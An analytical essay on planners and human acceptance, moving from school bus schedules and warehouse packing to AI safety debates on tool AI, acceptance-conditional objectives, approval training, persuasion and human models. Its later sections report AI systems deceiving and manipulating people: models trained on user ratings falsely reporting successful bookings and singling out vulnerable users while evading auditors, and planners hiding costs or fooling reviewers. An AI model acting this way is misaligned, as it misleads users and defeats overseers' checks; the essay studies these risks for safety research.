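Because each schedule took 30 seconds, officials could look at about 60 in the time the Boston method needed for one. If somebody noticed that a schedule split up two neighbouring schools, they could add a requirement to keep them together and immediately see how much worse the schedule became in other ways. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Lian and Martin argue that researchers and policymakers otherwise spend much of their time waiting for each other, and that reducing this dependence matters more than making either group faster.

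This is close to the propose-and-wait design, except that the planner offers a range of plans and the officials reject most of them with almost no effort. The tool doesn't need a complete model of what the officials want, and they may not have one themselves. *Optimization meets participation*, which applies a similar method to drawing school zones, observes that people often struggle to state their preferences before they see feasible plans.

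The district chose three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30, and moved all 133 schools to them in 2021. The new schedule saves nearly $5.5 million a year on buses. It also gives many nearby elementary schools the same finishing time, so their teachers can train together. These are real outcomes, unlike anything from the abandoned Boston schedule, but they don't include how much longer teenagers slept.

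*New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, the professional society that published the study, reports that a majority of the nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff surveyed approved of the changes. The survey took place after families had lived with the new times for most of a school year.

Georgia Tech's *Surprise?* (2023), a student poster by Shrey Patel, reports more mixed results. It counts 6,304 responses, mostly from parents, with an average satisfaction of 3.26 on a 1-to-5 scale where 3 is neutral. The larger figure may be the number of people who received the survey, in which case a little under a quarter replied.

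The average conceals large differences:

| Start time the family got | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

Families who got their second choice were already slightly dissatisfied on average. Satisfaction also fell by 0.031 points for each minute later a school started, so a move from 7:50 to 8:40 would lower it by about 1.5 points. The law was meant to give older students later starts, but SFUSD (2022), the school district, sent this survey to elementary and K-8 schools, so the results are weak evidence of how high school families felt.

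We can't credit the spreadsheet with the whole difference between the two cities. San Francisco had a legal deadline, and its schools were teaching online when officials made their choice, so the new times took effect when students returned to classrooms. A family that has to rebuild its routine anyway has less reason to resist a new start time. Neither city tried both methods, so nobody knows whether San Francisco would have accepted a single optimised schedule under the same conditions.

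### Predicting when packers will ignore instructions

A randomised experiment gives clearer evidence that predicting people's responses can improve a plan. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied Alibaba warehouses, where software tells workers which box to use for each order and how to pack it. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and those packages took longer to pack.

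Sun and colleagues identify two reasons for this. Sometimes workers have information that the software lacks and find a better solution, as with the items that fold. In other cases they don't follow an instruction because it is too complicated. A worker who can't quickly see how nine items fit into a small box may use a larger one.

The researchers built an algorithm that predicts where workers are likely to switch to a larger box and accounts for this in its instructions. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. For the packages they targeted, the switching rate fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Another summary of the trial, by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), gives slightly different rates, 30.1% and 24.5%, but nearly the same reduction.

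The predictor had clearly found the difficult packages. Under the old algorithm, workers switched boxes for nearly 30% of them, while the rate for departures of all kinds across all packages was 5.8%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's basic method uses a single θ for all recommendations, so it would have missed this difference.

Workers switched boxes less often under the new instructions, which is evidence of acceptance. We also need evidence about outcomes, such as the fall in packing time, because a planner can always reduce departures by recommending whatever people would have done anyway. If it told workers to use the largest box for every order, they would have no larger one to switch to, but the warehouse would waste a lot of cardboard. The shorter packing time shows that the new instructions did more than repeat the workers' own choices. Packers didn't need to understand the algorithm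 for either improvement to happen.

Workers still changed the box for almost a quarter of the targeted packages under the new algorithm, so it failed to predict or prevent most of the switching. Some of those changes may have been improvements, and an algorithm that learned to discourage them all would lose the benefit of the workers' knowledge.

### Reviewing the plans of language-model agents

Agents built on language models now write plans for everyday tasks and show them to people before acting. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used such an agent for six tasks of varying risk, including booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out one step at a time in a simulation. The researchers examined how people's involvement in planning and in execution affected their trust and the results.

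The agents worked well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out where necessary. But people easily trusted plans that seemed plausible but weren't good, so in this experiment their willingness to rely on a plan was a poor predictor of its outcome.

Suppose an agent plans to book a trip by finding the cheapest flights, choosing a connection, entering the passenger's details and paying. The user approves the plan because she would have taken the same steps. But the plan doesn't include checking that the second flight leaves from the airport where the first one lands. If the airports differ, she might notice during execution, when both names appear on the screen, but she would have had to imagine the problem while reading the plan. That could be one reason why involvement during execution helps.

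The flight plan would also score well on explicability, because the user expects every action in it. In Kulkarni and colleagues' system, the planner considers only plans that reach the goal in its own model, so the user never sees an expected plan that fails in that model. A language model may write a plan that reads well but has not passed any comparable check. Kulkarni and colleagues also mention a possible topic for later research, that a planner could deceive people by conforming to their mistaken expectations.

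Asking users to correct the plan helps only if they can tell what is wrong with it. The people in Tang and colleagues' planning benchmark often couldn't tell, or at least didn't say. An agent that gets a vague refusal may rewrite the plan until it looks acceptable without fixing the original mistake.

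## Seeking acceptance versus planning as if accepted

An agent that rewrites a refused plan until somebody approves it treats approval as the goal. Whether a planner does this depends largely on how its builders score its plans. AI safety researchers have argued about the right way to score plans since Karnofsky proposed tool AI in 2012.

### The tool AI exchange

In Karnofsky's proposal, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces with readers' comments, a tool and an agent are programs that both start by using the data they have to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises its calculation for the user, including the action's likely results and which other actions score well. Karnofsky argued that there is no reason to expect the summary to be deceptive, because the tool has no instruction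 to maximise anything through it. The tool might misread a question and rank the wrong action first, but it wouldn't try to persuade the user to choose it.

Karnofsky worked out the idea in a phone conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the two edited the transcript together (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had already argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague. In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky argued, among other things, that the reporting step is harder than it sounds. If a chess program recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, people may have no way to check that the protein will fold as predicted. Builders would therefore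 want explanations that users can follow, and the program would have to choose among them by predicting what the user will believe after reading each one. Reporting would then be an action that the program optimises, and the builders would have to specify what makes one report better than another.

Suppose a report scores well if it leaves the user with accurate beliefs. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and the program tells him with 99.999% certainty that he will die soon whatever he does. The patient despairs and ends his life. His death gets rid of the disease at no cost, as he asked, and the prediction is correct because the report made it come true.

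Scoring reports by their outcomes creates a different problem, because it can reward misleading reports. If the program rates a drug as the patient's best option, it can raise its score by understating the side effects so that he takes it.

These examples don't show that every report must go wrong. A route finder draws its result on a map by a fixed procedure, and no part of it predicts what the driver will think. The objection applies when something selects reports by their effect on readers. Such selection is easy to avoid for a driving route but harder to avoid for a plan too complicated for a fixed format.

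### Drexler's conditional score

Drexler agrees that an adviser optimised for results would manipulate its clients. He expects it, at the very least, to distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks so that fallible clients follow its advice. His remedy is the acceptance-conditional objective.

If v is a plan's worth and p(w) is its chance of acceptance when the report uses wording w, the two objectives are

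acceptance-seeking score = p(w)·v

acceptance-conditional score = v

The second score doesn't depend on the wording, so the planner can't raise it by being persuasive. In the transit example, even if a report that hides the demolition would raise plan A's chance of acceptance from 0.1 to 0.9, plan A's second score would stay the same.

| Proposal | Chance of acceptance | Acceptance-seeking score | Acceptance-conditional score |
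|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain report | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| A, demolition hidden | 0.9 | 90 | 100 |
| B, plain report | 0.6 | 42 | 70 |
| C, plain report | 0.9 | 36 | 40 |

The acceptance-seeking planner proposes B when its reports are plain, but switches to A once it can hide the demolition. It also has the most to gain from persuasion where people object most to a plan it rates highly. Raising the chance of acceptance to 1 would add 90 points to A's score under plain reports, 28 to B's and 4 to C's.

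The conditional planner also ranks A first, because it makes the same mistake about what A is worth. Suppose the neighbourhood is worth 150 to its residents, so A's real worth is −50. Proposing A with a plain report then loses 5 on average, since the council will probably refuse it, while proposing it with the demolition hidden loses 45. Drexler accepts that his objective won't remove harmful plans from the list. He leaves that to the quality of the options and their assessment, with help from predictors of human approval. He also wants the adviser to offer several options with different costs, benefits and risks, so clients don't have to reduce their preferences to a single measure.

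However, a planner that is indifferent to manipulation may still manipulate people. Both reports on plan A score 100, so the conditional objective gives the planner no reason to prefer the honest one. If its builders also reward brevity, even slightly, the report that leaves out the demolition could score higher because it is shorter. The builders would need a separate rule requiring reports to mention such things.

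The conditional score can also reward persuasion that affects what happens after the vote. If A's worth depends on passenger numbers, a report that exaggerates the trams' comfort might raise those numbers and therefore v.

### When acceptance is evidence about the plan

Drexler's argument assumes that the expected value of an outcome, given an action, doesn't depend on how likely the action is. This assumption can fail when people know something the planner doesn't, because their acceptance is then evidence about the plan's worth.

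Suppose a factory has a 50% chance of opening outside the city, and the council knows whether it will open but the planner doesn't. The council will hear one proposal. Plan X is worth 60 in either case, and the council would accept it. Plan Y, a line to the factory, is worth 100 if the factory opens and 0 if it doesn't, and the council would accept it only if the factory is opening.

| Plan | Average result of proposing it | Average worth, given that the council says yes | Average worth if the city builds it regardless |
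|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Y | 50 | 100 | 50 |

A planner that uses the middle column proposes Y and loses 10 on average compared with proposing X. A yes to Y would be good news about the factory, but proposing Y doesn't make the factory open. Statisticians call the middle column conditioning on acceptance, and the last column intervening to carry out the plan. A comment on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* raises the same problem. A tool could predict what happens if people carry out the action, or only if the program outputs it, and it might also treat people's eventual decision as evidence about the world. The commenter thought building a tool instead of an agent wouldn't remove these difficulties.

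Conditioning can also bring back an incentive to influence the vote. If an enthusiastic report persuaded the council to accept Y whether or not the factory was opening, Y's conditional score would be 50. If a discouraging report led the council to accept Y only when it was sure the factory was opening, the score would be 100. The discouragement does no harm here. But a planner could also raise its score by discouraging the council from accepting a decent plan except in the rare circumstances where it would be outstanding, and the city would then usually get nothing.

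Scoring plans by intervention removes this incentive, because Y scores 50 whatever the report contains. But it also ignores that a refusal can protect the city. If building Y without the factory would leave the city 80 worse off, Y's score under intervention falls to 10, although proposing Y still yields 50 because the council would refuse it if there were no factory. If the council will hear a second proposal, the best strategy is to propose Y and then X, which yields 80 on average. A planner that ignores what the council knows has no basis for preferring this order.

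### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a more general way to remove an incentive to influence people. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, and suggests a person's political beliefs as an example. Residents' beliefs about a tram line also fit, because the builders can't easily write down what residents ought to believe, and a planner that tried to change those beliefs could do a lot of damage.

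The method works as follows:

1. Draw a diagram of how the planner's action affects each part of the world, and how those parts affect the result.
2. Mark the delicate part, and cut every path by which the action could influence it.
3. Choose a default action, and predict what would happen to the delicate part if the planner took it.
4. Score each possible action as if the delicate part had turned out that way, whatever the action would really do to it.

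The score is U(a, Z_ā), where a is the action under consideration, ā is the default action, and Z_ā is the state of the delicate part under the default.

In the transit example, the action is the wording of a report, the delicate part is the residents' beliefs, and the default is a plain, complete report. Every report on A then scores 100 × 0.1 = 10, and every report on B scores 42. The planner proposes B and gains nothing by hiding the demolition. Unlike Drexler's objective, this one uses the chance of acceptance to choose the plan. But the planner needs a human model to predict how residents would respond to a plain report. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest simpler defaults, such as assuming that the delicate part stays as it is now.

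Their first test has an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent scores its options as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long route. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short route. A transit planner with this objective wouldn't start a false rumour in favour of plan A, but it would take advantage of one already spreading.

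The second test simulates a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in the topics it shows them. Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' preferences as delicate. The path-specific versions changed those preferences less than ordinary training did, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

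Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues think stability is hard to prove, and give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalising. They add that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't establish the effects the method needs to separate, so engineers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

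### Does a plan search have an aim for its reader?

These proposals assume that builders can decide what a planner's score rewards. People who work on AI safety have debated whether a planner could come to manipulate its readers even if its score doesn't depend on them.

One side accepts that displaying a plan affects the world but denies that a search has to take this into account. Suppose somebody builds a planner and asks it, for fun, how to make as many paperclips as possible. The search looks for a plan that would produce a lot of paperclips if somebody carried it out, rather than a text that would produce a lot of paperclips if somebody read it. On this view, assuming that the search must be trying to move its reader towards some goal attributes human motives to software.

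Critics reply that this difference soon disappears. When people see plans they dislike, they correct the planner, and each correction favours plans that people let through. The planner may end up behaving as if its builders had designed it to get plans past readers. Builders face a similar dilemma in training. Rewarding plans for looking effective may produce effective plans that nobody will use, but rewarding only the plans that people like enough to carry out also rewards plans that manipulate their readers.

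Under one suggested test, a plan is manipulative if reading it would, on average, make the operator more favourable to later plans. This test would flag flattery, but also an honest report that the previous tram line opened on time, which gives the operator a good reason to trust the planner.

The critics' argument depends on how people's answers are used. A driver can ignore a suggested route without changing how the route finder works. But if builders retrain a planner on the reports that councils accept, the councils' answers affect what it learns to produce. In the transit example, if the planner wrote equal numbers of both reports on A, the one that hides the demolition would supply nine accepted examples for every one from the plain report. The training would favour acceptance even if the search used a conditional score throughout.

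### Training on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a language model is rewarded for user approval. They repeatedly retrained a small, safety-trained model on its own conversations, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations included therapy, political questions, advice on risky actions, and travel bookings.

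Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking task, users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. They tended to give poor ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

In the therapy task, Williams and colleagues also tried making only some users vulnerable. These users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while behaving properly with everyone else. An auditor checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

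Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from that data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often changed little after training on user feedback.

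The main weakness of this evidence is that language models played all the users. Williams and colleagues say that their simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting, though they find it plausible for some small groups of users. The experiments show what training can do when some people reward harmful answers, but they don't measure how many real people would.

Even if developers never train planners on approval, customers might still choose planners whose plans they approve of. Drexler concedes that where developers compete for demand, the most appealing advice will often win even if it is harmful, and compares this to false news stories that attract attention. Suppose two equally large companies sell planners with the same conditional objective, which doesn't reward acceptance, but a chance difference in wording leads councils to accept 50% of one company's plans and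 60% of the other's. If each company's business grows in proportion to its acceptance rate, the second will be about six times as large as the first after ten rounds.

El and Zou (2025) later tested this kind of competition in *Moloch's Bargain* by optimising language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful, so such an instruction may not keep a planner truthful if its builders optimise it for acceptance.

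### How persuasive current systems are

The benefit of removing a planner's incentive to persuade depends on how persuasive the planner could be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people across 18,978 conversations. In the studies of attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The table compares each group's effect with that of a neutral chat.

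| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | Further advantage of AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics they expected to argue best, and they could win prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

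When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. The limits also reduced its average number of checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

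A conditional planner has no incentive to persuade, but it may still be very persuasive if it writes long, detailed reports, because volume alone seems to have an effect. Limiting the length of reports could reduce this effect, but would also leave less room to describe the plan's disadvantages.

The effect also extended to people's actions. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

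These effects are much smaller than the jump from 0.1 to 0.9 in the transit example, but they could change the outcome of a vote. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to people. If 10% of a city's residents supported plan A, and 48% of the rest changed their minds, support would reach about 53%. The 48% figure is probably too high for residents who would lose their homes. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked for a median of 14 minutes, and many residents wouldn't spend that long talking about trams.

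Most of the change in attitudes also faded. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A council that voted the week after such a campaign could commit the city to a line that most residents would oppose again before it opened.

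## The case for keeping human models out of the planner

Engineers could also make a planner less persuasive by withholding information about the people it would have to persuade. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant give six reasons to be wary of human models, only some of which involve persuasion. They do not claim that their arguments are decisive.

### When the planner knows its reviewers

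Kumar and Garrabrant imagine engineers who want a very capable AI system to design the mass transit network for a new city. They think they have made the system safe but aren't sure, so they test it on invented city data, and then on stranger invented data. The designs look reasonable, and the system supports them with arguments and measurements. The engineers must then decide whether to use it for the real city.

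Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the designs more if the system didn't model people. Such a system can't optimise for what looks good to reviewers, so a design that looks good is more likely to be good. A system that models people may have fitted its design partly to their judgement, and a review can't reveal this because it relies on the same judgement. They compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past papers instead of the course material, which makes a high mark weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

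Bayes' rule gives the chance that a design is good once it has passed review:

P(good | pass) = g·a / (g·a + (1 − g)·b)

Here g is the share of the planner's designs that are good, a is the chance that a good design passes, and b is the chance that a bad one passes.

Suppose one design in five is good, and that review passes 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. A pass then raises the chance that a design is good from 20% to 69%. If the planner has a model of its reviewers, it might get 98% of its good designs and 80% of its bad ones through, and a pass would raise the chance only to 23%. But modeling what people like might also help it design better networks. If 70% of its designs were good, a pass would mean a 74% chance of a good design, with the same pass rates. The table applies these invented rates to 100 designs in each case.

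| Planner | Good designs that pass | Bad designs that pass | Share of passes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know its reviewers | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Knows its reviewers, designs no better | 20 | 64 | 23% |
| Knows its reviewers, designs better | 69 | 24 | 74% |

So the argument depends on whether knowledge of people improves the designs more than it weakens the review. With these pass rates, about 65% of the informed planner's designs would have to be good for those that pass review to deserve as much trust as the uninformed planner's.

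The city would also have difficulty finding out whether the informed planner had reached that level. In a review of 20 of that planner's designs, the city could expect about 17 passes if a fifth of the planner's designs were good and about 19 if 70% were. Chance could easily hide that difference. For the uninformed planner, the city could expect about 5 passes if a fifth were good and about 13 if 70% were.

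One reply is that an accurate model of people would include their wish not to be fooled. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that people have this preference, but point out that the engineers would then depend on the system having learned it correctly. If it hasn't, they expect the system to fool its reviewers to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one.

The engineers could also let the planner model its ordinary reviewers but give it no information about a second, different check. Suppose this check passes 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones, and its errors are independent of the ordinary review's. Passing this check as well would raise the chance that a design is good from 74% to 96% for the better designer, and from 23% to 73% for the worse one.

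Such a check might not stay independent for long. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns that current AI systems train on a large fraction of the internet and might recognise any benchmark, either from training on it or by inference from other data. Useful benchmarks also tend to leave more traces in public data. If a city published its review criteria and past decisions, the next planner could learn from them.

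### Rejecting and debugging

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that removing human models doesn't completely solve the audit problem. If reviewers find a flaw in a design, the engineers will probably reject it and try to fix the system that produced it. Over several rounds, this process favours systems whose flaws reviewers don't notice.

Debugging has this effect because the engineers respond to the complaints. Suppose a design has ten flaws and reviewers can see six of them. Once the engineers fix those six, the design is better, but it passes with four flaws that nobody has seen. A fix might also hide a flaw instead of removing it, for example by leaving a disputed cost out of the summary. If the engineers asked the same planner for an unrelated design instead of fixing this one, a pass would still mean a 69% chance that the design was good.

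Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a planner that models people. A team of engineers might do 20 rounds of debugging, but a planner with a model of its reviewers could test a million designs against that model before showing anyone the best one.

### Bugs, manipulation and threats

Engineers might have a sound theory of how to make AI safe and still implement it incorrectly. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that such errors would be more dangerous in a system with a lot of information about people. In their toy example, a mistake reverses the sign of the system's objective, so it seeks the worst result instead of the best. A transit planner that scored only travel time would then propose slow trams, while one whose score contained an accurate model of what residents value would look for the scheme they would hate most.

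However, leaving out human models causes failures too. A planner without one can work exactly as its builders intended and still rank plan A first. A ban on human models might therefore make ordinary failures more common and the worst ones rarer. Kumar and Garrabrant are mainly concerned with the worst ones. Their argument is weaker for a planner that needs the council's agreement, since the council would presumably reject a scheme that everyone hated.

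A good psychological model of the engineers would also make it easier for a faulty system to manipulate them, because the system could predict which mistakes they were likely to make, which loopholes they might overlook, and how they would react to its behaviour. The usual reply is that a system also needs a reason to manipulate people, and an objective like Drexler's removes much of that reason. This depends on the engineers implementing the objective correctly, and Kumar and Garrabrant are worried about cases where they don't.

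People could exploit a planner that takes residents' welfare into account by threatening those residents. A landowner could threaten to harm a neighbourhood unless the planner routed the tram line past his property. A planner that scored only travel times wouldn't respond to that threat, although he could still threaten to sabotage the trams. Removing human values from the planner therefore limits how terrible an effective threat can be, but doesn't prevent threats. City councils have the same weakness, and we don't usually conclude that councillors should know less about what residents care about. Making the planner ignore threats might be a better protection, if engineers could find a reliable way to do it.

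### Simulated minds and unexpected agents

A sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". If a planner tested plan A on thousands of simulated residents, it might put thousands of minds through the loss of their homes. This is a reason to limit the detail of human models, but not to ban them all, because a formula that gives plan A a 0.1 chance of acceptance couldn't plausibly feel distress.

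Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a system built to predict people could end up containing agents with goals of their own. People pursue goals, so a search for a program that predicts them well may find one that also pursues goals, and its goals might differ from what the engineers wanted. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling makes this only slightly more likely.

Language models have since made this concern more concrete. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a system trained to continue human text learns to imitate many kinds of people, some of them malicious, and may pick up human goals such as self-preservation and seeking power. Its operators can't anticipate every situation that might trigger one of these imitations. The problem also affects a planner built on a language model, even if it never predicts a vote. A planner that predicts votes with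 a small formula would largely avoid the problem, even though its human model is explicit.

### The behaviorist genie

Yudkowsky considered a similar restriction before Kumar and Garrabrant's essay. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety, describes an AI that may model minds only in ways on an approved list. A "genie" is an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. This one would understand physical objects and technology extremely well. The name refers to psychologists in the tradition of B. F. Skinner, from a time when discussing what goes on inside people's minds brought scientists little prestige.

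The restriction would allow some modelling of people. For instance, the engineers might approve a model good enough for the planner to infer some of what they intend but not to manipulate them. They would then need a reliable way to detect every other attempt to model a person, or to model anything that people partly affect. For a transit planner, that includes traffic, land prices and noise at tram stops.

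Arbital suggests two ways to enforce the restriction:

- The AI could detect for itself when a problem is about to require a model of a mind, and switch to an approved model.
- Engineers could build an AI whose methods they fully know, give it little ability to model people, and have human monitors approve each new subject.

The monitors would have to stay alert for a long time. If the AI tried to open a new subject involving people once per second, the monitors would have to make 86,400 decisions each day.

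The restriction would also rule out several obvious ways to make AI safer and make it harder for the AI to work out what its users value, even for a single task. Engineers would still have to solve most of the other problems of building a safe genie. But Arbital considers it one of the few restrictions that might make an AI safer to build without making it too weak to do anything important.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in a comment on the entry that he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He thought this would probably require very good coordination and the failure of every reasonable alternative. He also doubted that the restriction would help much. If engineers could more or less control an AI until it started thinking about people, he would take that as a sign of a deeper fault that would probably cause trouble in some other way.

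### Garrabrant's revised reason

By February 2021, when he debated Shah, Garrabrant had changed his main reason for avoiding human models. The 2019 essay had warned that a system that models people is close to one that manipulates them. Garrabrant now measured that closeness by how hard it is for engineers to tell the two apart by looking inside.

If engineers can partly inspect a planner's reasoning, a ban on all human modelling only requires them to notice when the planner reasons about people at all. If they allow honest modelling, they have to distinguish a planner that predicts residents' objections to address them from one that predicts them to get around them. Both planners contain much the same information about residents. Garrabrant thought that 20 years of serious effort might enable engineers to tell whether a superintelligent system was reasoning about physics or about people.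 He saw no hope of telling whether such a system's reasoning about people was honest or manipulative.

Shah agreed that oversight gets harder when a task is close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about it. Engineers can search for situations that make a system misbehave, look for signs of deception in its internal workings, and check what it would have done in other circumstances. Much of their disagreement about human models came from this difference in optimism.

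Garrabrant's argument works much better for physics than for transit. A transit planner has good reasons to think about passengers all the time, so a ban that engineers could easily enforce might also stop the planner from working. If engineers made an exception for passengers, they would have to judge whether the planner was using it honestly, which is the same difficult judgment the ban was supposed to avoid.

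### What feedback reveals about people

Garrabrant partly answered Shah's view that a system's task matters more than the source of its feedback. He pointed out that many safety methods use feedback on how a system reaches its answer, as well as on the answer itself. One is iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), Christiano's proposal to train AI systems repeatedly on the work of human experts who have AI helpers.

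Someone who only marks a physics answer as right or wrong reveals very little about people. If they also comment on the reasoning, the system can learn how people think and what they find convincing. Shah accepted this point, which he said he hadn't appreciated before. Using made-up figures, he suggested that feedback on reasoning could multiply a physics system's information about people by ten, but might add only 1% for a sales or marketing system. The transit planner is probably in between, because it already learns a lot about passengers from its task but little about what convinces a reviewer.

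Without this feedback, the system would have to discover how to reason by itself, perhaps through a long process of trial and error resembling evolution. Its reasoning might then be alien to the people who oversee it. Garrabrant didn't know whether this risk was larger than the risk from human feedback, but he argued that the two were different enough to justify research on both approaches.

### Competition and stronger systems

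Shah thought that AI systems with no human models would probably be uncompetitive. AlphaFold shows that they can do some scientific work, but he would bet against teaching such a system to reason well about science in general, because reasoning is much easier to learn from people. Considering the plan as a whole, he thought IDA was over a hundred times more likely to work than avoiding human models. Garrabrant was pessimistic about every approach, so he wanted researchers to keep more options open, but he did not claim that avoiding human models was likely to work.

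Another argument against a ban on human models is that a planner needs a lot of information about people to be very useful. Suppose a city wants one of 1,024 possible transit networks. Each well-chosen yes-or-no fact about what the city wants halves the number of candidates, so ten facts are enough to identify the right one. A planner with only four of these facts still has 64 candidates left.

Some facts about people are more dangerous for a planner to have than others. Knowing that residents want a stop near the hospital would help a planner choose a transit network but would do little to help it deceive them about the cost. It might be possible to give a planner most of the useful facts and few of the dangerous ones, though no one has a precise way to separate them.

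In the debate, Shah also said that if a system were only somewhat smarter than people, he thought limiting it to science without human models would carry less risk than IDA, because it would probably know too little about its operators to succeed if it turned against them. He was much more worried about far more intelligent systems. If such a system had goals, it might seek more resources, start learning about the outside world and quickly learn about the people in it. He hoped that with IDA, engineers would at least have trained the system to try to do what people want.

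Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to rely on systems without human models forever. He hoped to use such systems to develop technology that would make a safer method possible. Shah did not object in principle to postponing the problem this way.

Someone in the audience asked about reasoning about agents in general. Even an AI that didn't know what people are like might try to attack whatever agent was running it. Garrabrant found this reasoning less frightening than human modelling but still dangerous, and he was unsure whether an AI could do anything very powerful without it.

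### Hiding information about humans

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), Christiano applies the same idea to a more specific case. Suppose engineers train an AI to answer questions and reward the answers that people judge to be correct. The engineers want honest answers, but the AI could also succeed by predicting what a person would say. If it knows very little about people, answering honestly might be easier to learn than predicting people's answers.

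Christiano describes two ways in which the AI might learn to imitate people's answers, and hiding information blocks only one of them:

- **The AI could reuse a human model that it already has.** If it had no information about people, it would have nothing to reuse. In practice, he thinks some information will inevitably leak in, because objects that people have made reveal how they think. The AI might then combine what it knows about the world with what it knows about people, and give answers that are only partly honest.
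- **The AI could work out how people see the world from the training answers.** Hiding other information doesn't prevent this, because the answers themselves reveal enough.

In the transit example, suppose engineers train a planner on reviewers' ratings of 10,000 past schemes but remove all other information about the reviewers. The planner could still learn that reviewers tend to approve schemes with attractive drawings. The engineers would have to withhold the ratings as well to prevent this.

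Christiano also compared the approach to "security through obscurity", which means protecting something only by keeping its defenses secret. A method that works only while the AI doesn't know certain facts becomes less reliable as the AI gets better at inferring them. He preferred methods that would still work if the AI understood people well, but was willing to reconsider if those failed.

One way to check that an AI lacks this information, discussed in a comment on his post, is to train a second AI to extract facts about people from the first one's internal state, and to train the first so that this fails. The second AI must not start out with those facts, because then its correct answers wouldn't show that the first AI contained them. Engineers can't test for this by repeating the training in worlds where people are different. If they instead give the second AI very little time to learn,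 the first might keep the information in a form that is hard to recognise.

This check would be easier for facts that differ between cities. The engineers could ask the second AI how residents of a particular city would vote, without telling it the real result, and see whether access to the planner's internal state improved its predictions. However, this would only test for knowledge of local opinion, and a planner without that knowledge could still understand very well how to persuade people in general.

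### Danger in the plans themselves

Some researchers object that the danger comes mostly from a powerful search for plans, whether the AI or a person carries them out. Many plans that would cure cancer, for example, involve getting money, equipment and influence, and many ways of getting these would harm people. An AI doesn't need to understand people to find such a plan. It also makes little difference whether the AI sends a dangerous DNA sequence directly to a laboratory or a person copies it into an email.

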